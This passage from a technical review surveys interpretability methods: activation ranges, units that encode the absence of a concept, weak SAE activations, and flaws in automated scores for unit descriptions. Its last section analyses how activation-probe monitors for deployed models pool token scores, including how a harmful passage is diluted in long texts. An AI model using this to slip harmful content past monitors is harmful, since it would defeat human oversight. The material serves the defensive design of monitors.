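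La Rosa and colleagues found that about 85 percent of the channels responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in their range. An earlier study that looked only at the highest activations had found 31 percent. La Rosa and colleagues warn that these judgments are subjective. Five descriptions of up to three concepts each also give a reader more chances to find two that seem unrelated. Oikarinen and Weng object that 15 concepts joined by logical operators are hard to understand, and that a much simpler linear explanation can be about as complete.

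### Activation ranges in language models

*Neurons Speak in Ranges* applies the idea to language models, but starts from known concepts instead of from clusters of activations. For each concept, such as a news topic, it calculates the mean and standard deviation of a neuron's activations on texts about that concept. It then assigns the concept this range:

mean − 2.5 × standard deviation to mean + 2.5 × standard deviation

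If the activations follow a bell curve, this includes almost 99 percent of them.

This approach allows for a concept's clearest examples to fall below the top of a neuron's activation range. One neuron in Llama-3.2-3B was linked to science and technology. Texts near the middle of its range were about computer chips, while texts near the top also involved business, such as subscription plans and stock exchanges. Someone reading only the highest activations could have mistaken it for a business neuron.

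To test the ranges, the study tried to make models worse at recognizing one concept without affecting the others. It either set the selected neurons to zero on every input or did so only when their activations fell in the concept's range. The table shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, on a dataset of news articles with four topics:

| Model and method | Target topic | Other topics |
|---|---|---|
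| GPT-2, whole neurons | 87 | 16 |
| GPT-2, range only | 85 | 6 |
| Llama, whole neurons | 93 | 66 |
| Llama, range only | 94 | 48 |

Using ranges did less damage to performance on the other topics in both models and had almost the same effect on the target. But Llama still lost about half its accuracy on the other topics. The range method also changes fewer activations, which could reduce the damage even if the ranges had little to do with the concepts.

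The measured overlap between concepts depends heavily on the model, although the study describes it as limited. For BERT, between 52 and 86 percent of comparisons between two concepts had an overlap below 25 percent, depending on the dataset. For Llama, the figure was between 4 and 27 percent. On a dataset of emotions, 42 percent of Llama's comparisons had an overlap above 75 percent.

The width of the ranges adds to the problem. Suppose two concepts have bell-shaped distributions with the same standard deviation and means two standard deviations apart. About 69 percent of one concept's activations then fall inside the other's range. The ranges overlap until the means are five standard deviations apart. An activation in a concept's range is therefore often weak evidence that the concept is present.

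### Units that respond to an absence

Some units become more active when a concept is missing. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) say a unit encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an input lowers the unit's activation. This requires a negative weight from something that detects the concept, and positive input that keeps the unit active when the concept is missing.

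For example, suppose a unit adds 6 when an image shows an Irish setter and subtracts 6 when it shows a Sussex spaniel:

| Image | Sum before ReLU | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Setter | 6 | 6 |
| Setter and spaniel | 0 | 0 |
| Spaniel | −6 | 0 |
| Car | 0 | 0 |

The neuron's strongest examples show setters, so they don't reveal that spaniels also affect it. Reading the whole range of activations after ReLU doesn't help, because a spaniel and a car both give zero. The difference between them is visible only in the sums before ReLU, or when a spaniel is added to a picture of a setter.

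Hesse and colleagues tested for this in the final layers of three image networks. For each unit, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a random corner. In ResNet-50, the average activation was 0.18 without a patch and 0.16 with a random patch. A patch chosen because it produced the unit's lowest activations reduced the average to 0.03. In VGG19, the three averages were 2.98, 2.68 and 0.94. Covering part of the image therefore explains only a small part of the drop with the chosen patch.

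They found that adding a concept marked with NOT in earlier logical descriptions lowered activations no more than adding a random patch did. In those descriptions, "AND NOT dog" means only that the active area doesn't overlap with dogs, whether or not dogs suppress the unit.

Hesse and colleagues found that channels important for recognizing one dog breed often seemed to be suppressed by features of similar breeds. In one example, a channel important for border collies had its lowest activations on patches from Leonbergers. This could help a network tell the breeds apart, but they inspected the examples by eye and didn't measure how common the pattern is.

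A network can also learn a misleading shortcut from the absence of a feature. In another experiment, they trained a network on pictures of skin lesions where every benign lesion and no malignant one had a colored patch. A standard correction discouraged the network from using the patch as evidence that a lesion was benign. But the network could still use a missing patch as evidence of malignancy, and it detected only 17 percent of malignant lesions that had a patch. Correcting for both shortcuts raised this to 43 percent, still far below the 88 percent it detected among malignant lesions without a patch.

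### The dispute over weak activations

SAE latents are meant to have one meaning each, but they usually match their labels less well at low activations. Bricken and colleagues measured this for their Arabic-script latent. Arabic script made up 0.13 percent of the training data, but 98 percent of the tokens that activated the latent above 5, 81 percent of all the tokens that activated it, and 25 percent of those that barely did. Most of the tokens with the weakest activations were therefore not Arabic script, although Arabic was still almost 200 times as common among them as in the data overall.

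Some apparent errors come from the test rather than the latent. Bricken and colleagues also studied a latent for DNA sequences, using an automatic test that looked for strings of the letters A, T, C and G. In nearly all the disagreements they show, the latent had fired correctly and the test was too strict, for instance rejecting a sequence because it contained a space.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger model. They chose four latents with straightforward interpretations and had another model rate how well about a thousand activations of each latent matched its label. Strong activations matched well, and weaker ones less well. The "Golden Gate Bridge" latent was most active on references to the bridge and less active on other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. A latent for transit infrastructure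 was weakly active on instructions about which holes to use when fitting mechanical parts together.

They list several possible explanations:

- The model uses the strength of an activation to represent its confidence that the concept is present.
- The latent responds most strongly to central examples of a concept and weakly to related ones.
- The SAE hasn't separated the model's features cleanly.
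- Other features interfere because their directions aren't fully independent.
- The label is slightly wrong, and the error is easier to see at low activations.

A small error in a latent's direction can make it activate weakly on the wrong feature. Suppose a latent is tilted 10 degrees from the intended feature toward an unrelated one. At a strength of 10, the intended feature alone produces an activation of about 9.8, while the unrelated feature alone produces about 1.7. The strongest examples would all look correct, even though the latent also responds to the unrelated feature.

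Templeton and colleagues don't expect very weak activations to be especially meaningful. They report that setting small activations to zero can make latents more specific without greatly increasing the SAE's reconstruction error. They also argue that the largest activations affect the model's behavior most.

The first of these points is weaker than it seems because reconstruction error is calculated from squared differences. Removing an activation one tenth as strong as another adds only about one hundredth as much error, so the measure gives little weight to small activations whether or not the model uses them.

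The forum post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* takes the opposite view, arguing that naming latents after their strongest examples gives "a false sense of security" because the Golden Gate Bridge latent is usually active on text unrelated to the bridge. This is compatible with the findings of Templeton and colleagues, who were describing the strongest activations, while the post counts every activation equally. The same disagreement arises for the unit that responds to X and Y, because X accounts for all of its top 20 inputs but only 2.4 percent of the inputs that activate it.

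A stronger reason to care about weak activations is that later layers may use them. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on each token in Templeton and colleagues' SAEs. Suppose one latent has an activation of 10 and 200 others have activations of 0.3. If a later unit gave them all a weight of 1, the weak activations would contribute 60 in total and the strong one 10. If each weight were randomly 1 or -1, the weak activations would mostly cancel, leaving a total with a typical size of about 4. Weak activations that are individually noise can therefore still matter if their contributions have the same sign.

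If later layers use weak activations, a label that fails at low activations misdescribes what the model computes. The most direct test would be to remove only the weak activations and measure how the model's output changes. Bricken and colleagues provide some evidence that moderate activations matter. Removing their Arabic-script latent made the model worse at predicting Arabic text even where the latent was about half as active as in their top examples, though the effect was smaller. This doesn't show whether the weakest activations matter.

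### The intruder test

Another way to study weak activations is to test whether the texts that cause them have anything recognizable in common. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) used an intruder test that doesn't require a written label. A judge sees five short texts and has to pick out the one that doesn't activate a latent. The other four come from the same decile of the latent's activations, so they activate it at a similar strength. Random guessing would be right 20 percent of the time.

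The authors served as the human judges for 56 latents from a small language model, SmolLM2 135M. They were right 65 percent of the time overall and 78 percent in the highest deciles. A third of the latents had scores above 80 percent, and one in seven had scores below 30 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for the same latents correlated with the human scores at about 0.85, although Claude usually did somewhat worse.

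Accuracy was up to 20 percentage points lower in the lowest deciles than in the highest, but still clearly above chance. For the most interpretable latents, it stayed above 75 percent even in the lowest deciles. These results suggest that weak activations are not only noise.

These results don't show that one label fits the whole range, because the four matching texts always come from the same decile. The unit that responds to X and Y could score very well, because in nine of its ten deciles the judge would see four examples of Y and one unrelated text, and could easily find the intruder without learning that the strongest examples show X. The test also can't show whether the model uses what the texts have in common.

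Paulo and Belrose therefore ran a second version in which all five texts activated the latent but one came from a different decile. If a latent signaled only whether one concept was present, texts from different deciles would look alike and accuracy would be close to 20 percent. Llama 3.1 70B, their judge model, reached 51 percent when four texts came from the highest decile and the intruder came from the lowest. They conclude that most latents can't both be purely on-or-off and have a single meaning.

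When the four texts came from low deciles, the judge never did much better than chance. With a strongly activating intruder, it was right only about 13 percent of the time. This may be because strongly activating texts resemble each other closely, so a weak one stands out, while weakly activating texts are too varied for a strong one to look out of place. If latents simply represented how much of a concept was present, the results should have been similar in both directions.

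How well a label fits at low activations also depends on the method that produced the latents. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) compared SAEs with transcoders, a related method. They based their descriptions on examples from ten parts of the activation range, then tested the descriptions on new examples from the same parts. Accuracy fell toward the lower end of the range for both methods, but more slowly for transcoders. Some of the vagueness of weak SAE activations therefore probably comes from the SAE rather than the model.

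A label based on the strongest examples may be good enough for someone who plans to clamp a latent (hold its activation at a chosen high value), but someone who wants to explain what the model does with ordinary text needs to know where the label stops being accurate. For the Golden Gate Bridge latent, they would need the activation level above which nearly all examples mention the bridge, and a description of the other landmarks that activate it below that level.

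## Writing and scoring a description of a unit

A language model can have hundreds of thousands of neurons and an SAE can have millions of latents, too many for people to read examples from every unit's whole activation range. Researchers instead use one language model to write a short description of each unit from examples, then test how well another model can predict the unit's activations from that description alone. They choose examples twice, once for writing the description and once for scoring it. If both choices favor the strongest activations, a wrong description can get an excellent score.

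### Explainer and simulator

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, developed this method at OpenAI and used GPT-4 to describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, set out the steps:

1. Run the network on 50,000 texts and record the neuron's activation on every token.
2. Show a language model, the explainer, texts from the 20 that activate the neuron most strongly, along with the activations, and ask for a short description.
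3. Give the description to another model, the simulator, and ask it to predict the neuron's activation on each token of some texts.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. This is the description's score.

Bills and colleagues also had a more direct test, called ablation scoring. They replaced the neuron's activations with the simulator's predictions, ran the network and measured how much its output changed:

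ablation score = 1 − (change in output with predicted activations) / (change in output with the neuron's mean activation)

The score is 1 if the predictions leave the output unchanged and 0 if they do no better than using the mean every time. This test takes a lot of computation, so the researchers mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

Random texts are a poor basis for the correlation because most neurons are rarely active. If a neuron is active in one text in a thousand, a sample of five random texts will include such a text about 0.5 percent of the time. If the actual activations don't vary, the correlation is undefined. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported scores on a mixture of the strongest texts and random ones, known as top-and-random sampling. Atkinson and Feucht give another reason for including the strongest texts. A polysemantic neuron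 may have no short description that fits all its activations, and top-and-random scores give some idea of how well the method would work if researchers had solved that problem.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* used a similar method for SAE latents. GPT-4 wrote each description from five strong examples, and GPT-3.5 predicted activations on five other strong examples and five random texts, 640 tokens in all. According to the paper, random texts alone would be better if the sample were large enough. The average scores exclude the rarest latents, those whose activation varies in fewer than 20 of the 50,000 texts.

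Most descriptions of GPT-2's neurons scored poorly. In its announcement of the work, OpenAI reported that more than 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. According to Atkinson and Feucht, scores were lower in later layers and fell sharply for larger networks.

Bills and colleagues raised the scores by changing the unit instead of the description. They started with a random direction, then alternated between having GPT-4 describe it and adjusting it to better fit the simulator's predictions. In one layer, this produced an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. Some of that gain may come from weaknesses in the score, since the procedure favors any direction that scores well, whether or not its description is right.

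### How a wrong description gets a high score

One neuron in the OpenAI study is active at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop". *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) reports that a description covering every use of "stop" still gets a high score. The texts that activate the neuron most strongly all contain the word, and hardly any random texts do, so the simulator's predictions are right almost everywhere they are tested.

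Suppose the scoring set has ten texts of 64 tokens, five that activate the neuron most strongly and five chosen at random. Each of the top five contains one "stop", which activates the neuron equally in all of them. If the random texts don't contain the word, the description "stop" has a correlation of 1. If one of them contains it once, the simulator makes one false prediction and the correlation falls to 0.91. But if "stop" is ten times as common outside the phrases that activate the neuron as in them, the correlation over all text is about 0.30.

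Huang and colleagues make the same point with an imaginary neuron that is active only on "2000" but is described as active on "2000 and 2001". If one text in a thousand contains "2001", five random texts have about a 0.5 percent chance of revealing the error. Gao and colleagues warn that the problem gets worse as SAEs grow, because their latents become rarer and more specific.

To measure how often such errors occur, Huang and colleagues audited 300 of the neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. They prepared two sets of sentences for each neuron. For one set, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put each in a sentence. For the other, the researchers searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether each passage fit the description.

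On average, the neurons were active on 64 percent of the inputs that fit their descriptions, and only 50 percent of the inputs that activated them fit those descriptions. If each neuron is treated as a detector of what its description names, the first figure is recall and the second is precision. Huang and colleagues use the two terms the other way round. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is the same under either convention, was 0.56. One neuron described as "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday" in another sentence, and it was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia.

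This audit is strict in counting any activation above zero, so a description can fit all the strong activations and still lose points for the weak ones. That may partly explain why only half of the activating inputs matched. It can't explain why the neurons failed to respond to 36 percent of the inputs that did fit, since even a tiny activation would have counted. The original scores also didn't predict which of these neurons would do well. Their correlation with F1 was −0.1, but all 300 neurons had scores between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range makes a relationship hard to detect.

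*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) tested how well a rule can score on OpenAI's scoring sets without using any description. In the published data for 400 neurons, the five strongest texts always come first. A rule that predicts an activation of 1 throughout those five texts and 0 in all the others scored 0.227 and beat GPT-4 on 287 of the neurons. GPT-4 didn't see the texts in this order, so it couldn't have relied on their position. But the result suggests that a simulator can get much of its score just by telling the strongest texts from random ones, without knowing which tokens activate the neuron.

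Gao and colleagues tried descriptions that a program can check. Their method, an improved version of Neuron to Graph, takes up to 16 random texts that activate a latent and cuts each down to the shortest ending that still produces at least half the original activation. It then replaces any token that doesn't matter with a wildcard. For the neuron above, the result might be a pattern such as "don't stop". A program can search a large amount of text for every match, so finding false predictions takes little compute. But such patterns can't express ideas like "sad endings". Huang and colleagues also suggest using a programming language for descriptions, because ordinary language is too vague. For example, they ask whether the description "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes question marks.

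### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the model has to predict a number for every token. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, ask the model for yes-or-no answers instead. They reason that an SAE latent is zero on almost all text, so predicting whether it is active matters more than predicting how active it is.

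In their detection test, a language model reads the description and five short texts, and judges which texts activate the latent. In fuzzing, some tokens in each text are highlighted, and the model judges whether the highlighted tokens fit the description. The researchers compared the scores with people's ratings of 81 descriptions, and estimated what it would cost to score 100,000 latents on 100 texts each with Llama 3.1 70B:

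| Test | Cost | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | $588 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.69 |
| Simulation | $3,600 | 0.60 |

A description can score well on one test and poorly on another because the tests require different information. A latent for web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. Fuzzing only required the model to distinguish highlighted pieces of links from other highlighted text, while simulation required it to identify which part of the address activates the latent. Another latent, for verbs that link a subject to further information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection, because its description identified the right kind of word but not the contexts in which the latent responds to it. Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one test.

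Both tests are easier than judging ordinary text, because half of their examples activate the latent. Suppose a latent is active in one ordinary text in a thousand, and a model using its description correctly judges 90 percent of activating texts and 90 percent of other texts. The description's detection score would be 0.90, but fewer than 1 percent of the ordinary texts the model picked out would activate the latent.

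The negative examples are also usually too easy. Random texts seldom contain the word "stop", so detection would miss the error in the description of the "don't stop" neuron, just as top-and-random scoring does. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest taking negative examples from texts that activate similar latents. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* found a more basic flaw in delphi, the software Paulo and colleagues released. In fuzzing, delphi always highlights the token at index 24 of a 32-token negative example. In texts that activate the latent, only 2.8 percent of the strongest activations fall there, so the highlight's position can reveal which examples are negative.

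### Which examples the explainer should read

Paulo and colleagues also tested how the choice of examples affects the description. They gave Llama 3.1 70B 40 short texts for each latent from an SAE with about 131,000 latents, trained on Gemma 2 9B. The texts were either the strongest examples, a random sample of those that activated the latent, or equal numbers from different parts of the activation range. They then scored the descriptions on 100 activating texts, ten from each decile, and 100 others. These are the median scores for more than 500 latents:

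| Examples shown to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Spread across the range | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| None (a random description) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The embedding test uses a small model to measure how similar each text is to the description. It ranks the strongest examples first, while the other two tests rank them last. All these differences are small compared with the variation between latents. Half of the fuzzing scores fell between 0.64 and 0.83 with the strongest examples, and between 0.69 and 0.87 with examples from across the range. Other choices mattered about as much. Showing 40 random examples instead of 10 raised the median fuzzing score from 0.73 to 0.76. Using the 70-billion-parameter Llama as the explainer instead of the 8-billion-parameter one raised it from 0.70 to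 0.76.

The choice of examples consistently affects the kind of mistakes that descriptions lead to, which the averages don't show. Descriptions based on the strongest examples are concise and specific. They are better at ruling out texts that don't activate the latent but worse at recognizing texts that activate it weakly. Descriptions based on random examples cover more of the range of activations. Paulo and colleagues say that sampling by decile can make descriptions too broad to be meaningful.

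Two latents show that neither the strongest examples nor random examples always lead to the better description. From its strongest examples, one latent appeared to be about buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect. Random examples showed that it also responded to words such as "buff" and "Buffy", and the fuzzing score rose from 0.80 to 0.95. The other latent responded to descriptions of food, especially leftovers. The description based on its strongest examples captured this and scored 0.89. From random examples, the explainer produced a vague statement about prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity, which scored 0.57.

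The scoring method favors descriptions that cover the whole range, since it takes equal numbers of activating texts from every decile. Paulo and colleagues point out that this advantage would disappear if they scored only the strongest examples, as many earlier studies did. Someone who wants to know what a latent's strong activations mean may reasonably prefer the narrower description. When tests take little compute, a researcher can write one description from each kind of sample and keep the one that scores higher, as long as they report its score on new texts, because the score used to choose it would exaggerate its quality.

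A different random draw of examples can also produce a different description. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) drew 10 texts at random from a latent's top 100, wrote and scored a description, and did this five times. It found that choices in the process accounted for most of the variation in scores, so a small difference in scores between two SAEs is hard to interpret if the researchers used different procedures.

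The choice of text also determines which latents get a description. Paulo and colleagues found that 15 percent of the latents in the larger Gemma SAE were never active on 10 million tokens from the web dataset RedPajama. The figure was 1 percent on the Pile, which is closer to the SAE's training data.

A good score doesn't establish that the network learned the concept. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) trained SAEs on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random weights. Fuzzing scores for 100 latents from each SAE did not distinguish the trained models from the random ones. Paulo and colleagues did get low scores, about 0.55, when the SAE's weights were random instead of the language model's. A low score can mean that the latent has no clear meaning or that the explainer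 wrote a bad description, as Paulo and Belrose note.

### Testing the scores

Oikarinen and colleagues tested whether 18 scores can be used to detect a wrong description. Each of their two tests started with a concept that fits a unit. In the first, they removed half of the concept's labels at random to imitate a description that is too narrow. In the second, they added labels to random inputs until there were twice as many, to imitate one that is too broad. A usable score should fall in both tests.

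Oikarinen and colleagues' pet unit, which is active on two dogs and a cat out of six animals, shows why precision or recall alone isn't enough to score a description. The table gives the unit's precision and recall. Oikarinen and colleagues swap the two terms, so they call the table's precision "recall" and its recall "precision".

| Description | Precision of the unit | Recall of the unit | Intersection over union | F1 |
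|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

For a unit that responds to pets, the descriptions "pet" and "animal" get the same precision, and "pet", "dog" and "cat" get the same recall. In a common test, people judge whether a unit's strongest examples fit a description. This measures only precision, so it can't show that a description is too broad.

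Other scores fail only when the concept is rare. Suppose a unit gives 1 on 100 of 50,000 inputs and 0 on the rest, and the correct description fits exactly those 100. Every score below is then 1, and the two tests change it as follows:

| Score | Half the labels removed | Labels doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Intersection over union | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy | 0.999 | 0.998 |
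| AUC | 0.75 | 0.999 |
| Mean activation difference | 0.999 | 0.50 |

Accuracy barely changes because the description is still right about almost all of the inputs that neither show the concept nor activate the unit. AUC is the probability that a random active input fits the description better than a random inactive one, counting ties as half. Wrongly labeling 100 of the 49,900 inactive inputs hardly affects it. The mean activation difference is instead insensitive to missing labels. If half of the labels are missing, the unlabeled inputs include 50 that activate the unit, but these barely change the average of nearly 50,000.

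With yes-or-no labels, AUC equals the average of the accuracy on active inputs and the accuracy on inactive inputs. Detection and fuzzing measure nearly the same thing when they use equal numbers of active and inactive inputs, so they too are likely to tolerate overly broad descriptions of rare latents.

For top-and-random correlation, Oikarinen and colleagues drew 25 inputs from the top 0.2 percent and 25 at random. In the example above, the 25 random inputs would include any of the wrongly labeled inputs about 5 percent of the time. The other 95 percent of the time, the score would stay at 1 despite the doubled labels.

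Oikarinen and colleagues ran the tests on simulated units and on real ones from eight settings in vision and language. A score passed if it fell by more than 0.001 for over 90 percent of the units in each test. Five passed:

- correlation
- cosine similarity
- F1
- intersection over union
- AUPRC, the area under the curve that plots precision against recall

Precision of the unit, AUC and top-and-random correlation failed the test that doubled the labels, with top-and-random correlation falling for only 60 percent of the real units. The mean activation difference failed the test that removed half of the labels, and accuracy and rank correlation failed both tests. The results were almost the same when a real broader category replaced the random extra labels. When concepts applied to more than a tenth of the inputs, every score except precision of the unit could detect the extra labels, so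 the choice of score matters most for rare units such as SAE latents.

Passing shows only that a score responds to these errors, so Oikarinen and colleagues also used units whose function they already knew, such as the output units of image classifiers. They scored every combination of unit and description, and measured how well each score ranked the correct combinations above the incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0, ranking quality was 0.88 for correlation, 0.87 for cosine similarity, 0.84 for AUPRC, 0.81 for both F1 and intersection over union, and 0.66 for top-and-random correlation. It was only 0.09 for rank correlation, which depends mostly on the order of the many inactive inputs.

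Part of the gap between 0.88 and 0.66 probably comes from sample size, since top-and-random correlation used only 50 inputs. Fifty purely random inputs might have done even worse, because they would often include no example of the concept. Recall of the unit also reached 0.80 despite failing when labels were missing, so the two simple tests are better at detecting particular errors than at predicting overall performance. Cosine similarity depends heavily on a unit's average activation, a weakness that neither test detects.

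Some researchers avoid the shortage of examples by having a model write new ones. Atkinson and Feucht describe a method, SASC, that generates texts that fit a description and measures how much more active the unit is on them than on other text. This would expose the error in the description "stop", because most of the generated texts wouldn't contain "don't stop" or "can't stop". But a description that is too narrow can score very well, since the method doesn't search for activating texts that the description misses. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that all scores based only on generated inputs share this bias.

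### A crowd study of the whole range

Calculating a correlation over a whole dataset requires a label for every input, which is expensive when people supply the labels. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) estimate that labeling 50,000 images for one description of one neuron would cost $600. They reduced the cost by choosing images more efficiently and making better use of raters' answers.

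Importance sampling determines which images are used. It draws informative images more often, then corrects for this by giving them less weight. An image is informative if its activation and its label are both far from average, because it then has a large effect on the correlation. The labels aren't known in advance, so SigLIP, the model that matches images with text, estimates them. If an image is drawn 50 times as often as it would be under uniform sampling, each draw counts one fiftieth as much in the result. One draw in five is uniform, so every image can be selected.

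Top-and-random sampling also draws strong activations more often than they occur, but it doesn't correct for this. Correcting the weights alone wouldn't let it reliably detect descriptions that are too broad, because a few random inputs would still seldom include one where the description wrongly predicts activation. Importance sampling with SigLIP helps because it also favors images that seem to fit the description but don't activate the neuron.

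Raters were also wrong about 23 percent of the time. If a concept is rare, most of a single rater's yes answers will be wrong. The researchers therefore combined the raters' answers with a prior probability that the concept is present. With a prior of 5 percent, two yes answers out of three raise the probability to only 15 percent, although a majority vote would count the concept as present. Three yes answers raise it to 66 percent.

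Importance sampling reduced the number of images needed by a factor of about 13, and the new way of combining answers reduced the number of ratings per image by a factor of about 3. Together, they cut the cost about fortyfold. The earlier version of the study, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), had estimated factors of 30 and 5, based on fewer neurons and a lower error rate among raters.

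The full study covered 100 neurons in each of two image networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. Raters judged descriptions from five methods, with 180 images per description and three raters per image, at a cost of $2,160. Linear explanations did best even when limited to one concept each, but the best correlations were only about 0.2, which means that the presence of the concept accounts for about 4 percent of the variance in a neuron's activations.

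Two methods that use large language models to write detailed descriptions, MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect, did no better than simpler ones. The researchers think this is partly because both focus on strong activations, which makes their descriptions too specific. Linear explanations had an advantage because the method fits activations across the whole range and does so with SigLIP, which the study also used to choose images and set the prior probabilities. In the earlier version, linear explanations led the next-best method on ViT-B/16 by 0.05 with SigLIP's prior and by 0.03 with the same prior for every image. The standard error of each average was about 0.02, so the smaller lead could be due to chance.

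### Several concepts for one unit

One reason for the low correlations is that a single concept often doesn't cover everything a unit responds to. If a unit responds to dogs and cars, "dogs" alone is too narrow, and so is "cars". *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* used SigLIP in place of raters to compare methods that combine concepts. On ResNet-50, the correlation for linear explanations based on ImageNet labels rose from 0.18 with one concept to 0.29 with an average of about four.

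Using more concepts in a description didn't always improve its score. INVERT, which joins concepts with logical operators, improved from 0.19 to 0.23 on ResNet-50 when it could use three concepts instead of one, but fell from 0.13 to 0.11 on ViT-B/16. Clustered compositional explanations, which describe five activation ranges separately, scored 0.10 on ResNet-50 with five concepts in total and 0.15 with 15. These scores may understate the value of describing ranges separately, because the method's labels don't include the animal species that many of these neurons respond to.

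### Where correlation can mislead

Correlation gives strong activations much more weight than weak ones. Take the unit from the previous section that gives 9 on 50 inputs showing X and 4 on 2,000 inputs showing Y, and suppose there are 100,000 inputs in total. If X produced an activation of 40 instead of 9, the ranking of the descriptions would change:

| Description | Correlation if X gives 9 | Correlation if X gives 40 |
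|---|---|---|
| X | 0.34 | 0.85 |
| Y | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| X or Y | 0.98 | 0.66 |

In the right-hand column, "X" scores higher than "X or Y" even though it misses 98 percent of the inputs that activate the unit. The complete description scores lower because it predicts the same activation for both concepts. A description that also gave the strengths, such as "40 for X and 4 for Y", would have a correlation of 1. F1 with a threshold at zero would be higher for "X or Y" in both cases, but it would not reflect the difference in strength. Reporting both correlation and F1 shows whether a description fits most of the activating inputs or only the strongest.

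Rare latents are also expensive to score on a uniform sample. If a latent is active in one text in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 texts has less than a 10 percent chance of including any that activate it. The sample would need 100,000 texts to include ten activating ones on average. At the prices Paulo and colleagues give for detection, testing 100,000 latents on that many texts each would cost about $588,000 instead of $588.

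A more practical approach is to combine three kinds of text: some that activate the unit at various strengths, some that fit the description whether or not they activate it, and some drawn at random. For the description "stop", a word search would supply the second kind and quickly show that the neuron doesn't activate on most uses of the word. To estimate a correlation for ordinary text, the researcher would then have to weight each text to account for how likely the procedure was to select it.

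## Choosing a statistic for monitoring a deployed model

A monitor for a deployed model decides whether to flag each conversation, often while the model is still writing. It can use a unit that responds to something dangerous, such as requests for help with a cyberattack. The unit gives one activation per token, so a pooling rule must combine thousands of activations into one score. The monitor flags the conversation if the score is above a threshold.

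The unit is usually a probe, a direction that researchers train for monitoring rather than find among the model's neurons or latents. A linear probe's score for a token is a weighted sum of a layer's activations, and training adjusts the weights so that harmful texts score higher than harmless ones. Probes need very little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, estimate that their probe needs about a million times less computation than a separate language model used as the monitor.

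### Ways to combine token scores

McKenzie and colleagues tested all of these rules except the mean of the top *k*:

| Rule | Score of the text |
|---|---|
| Mean | average of all the token scores |
| Maximum | highest token score |
| Last token | score of the final token |
| Mean of the top *k* | average of the *k* highest token scores, wherever they occur |
| Highest rolling average | highest average over any *w* tokens in a row |
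| Softmax-weighted mean | average with each token's weight proportional to exp(score / φ) |
| Attention-weighted mean | average with each token's weight proportional to exp(relevance) |

The temperature φ controls how strongly the softmax rule favors high scores. The result is almost the maximum when φ is close to zero and almost the mean when φ is very large. In the attention rule, relevance comes from a second trained direction, so a token can have a large weight without a high score.

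### Dilution and chance spikes

Suppose ten tokens in a row in the middle of a harmful text score 5, while the rest score 0.1. Every token in a harmless text scores 0.1, except that one may spike to 5 by chance. With a φ of 1 for the softmax rule, the results are:

| Rule | Harmful, 2,000 tokens | Harmless with one spike, 2,000 tokens | Harmful, 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
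| Maximum | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Last token | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Mean of the top ten | 5 | 0.59 | 5 |
| Highest ten-token average | 5 | 0.59 | 5 |
| Softmax-weighted mean | 2.07 | 0.41 | 0.16 |

The mean dilutes the harmful passage. The mean activation is 0.12 for the shorter harmful text and 0.10 for a harmless one, but at 100,000 tokens the difference shrinks to 0.0005. Harmless texts on different subjects could easily differ by more than that. The last token's activation does not help detect the passage in this example, although in a real model it may carry information about earlier tokens.

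The maximum doesn't average a harmful passage with the rest of the text, but a chance spike on a harmless token can produce the same value. If one harmless token in 100,000 spikes, the maximum wrongly flags about 2 percent of harmless texts that are 2,000 tokens long and 63 percent of those that are 100,000 tokens long.

Averaging over ten tokens reduces a single spike to 0.59. The mean of the top ten activations and the highest ten-token rolling average give the same results here, but they would differ if the harmful tokens were scattered through the text. The mean of the top ten would still be 5, while the highest rolling average would fall to 0.59, the same as for a single chance spike.

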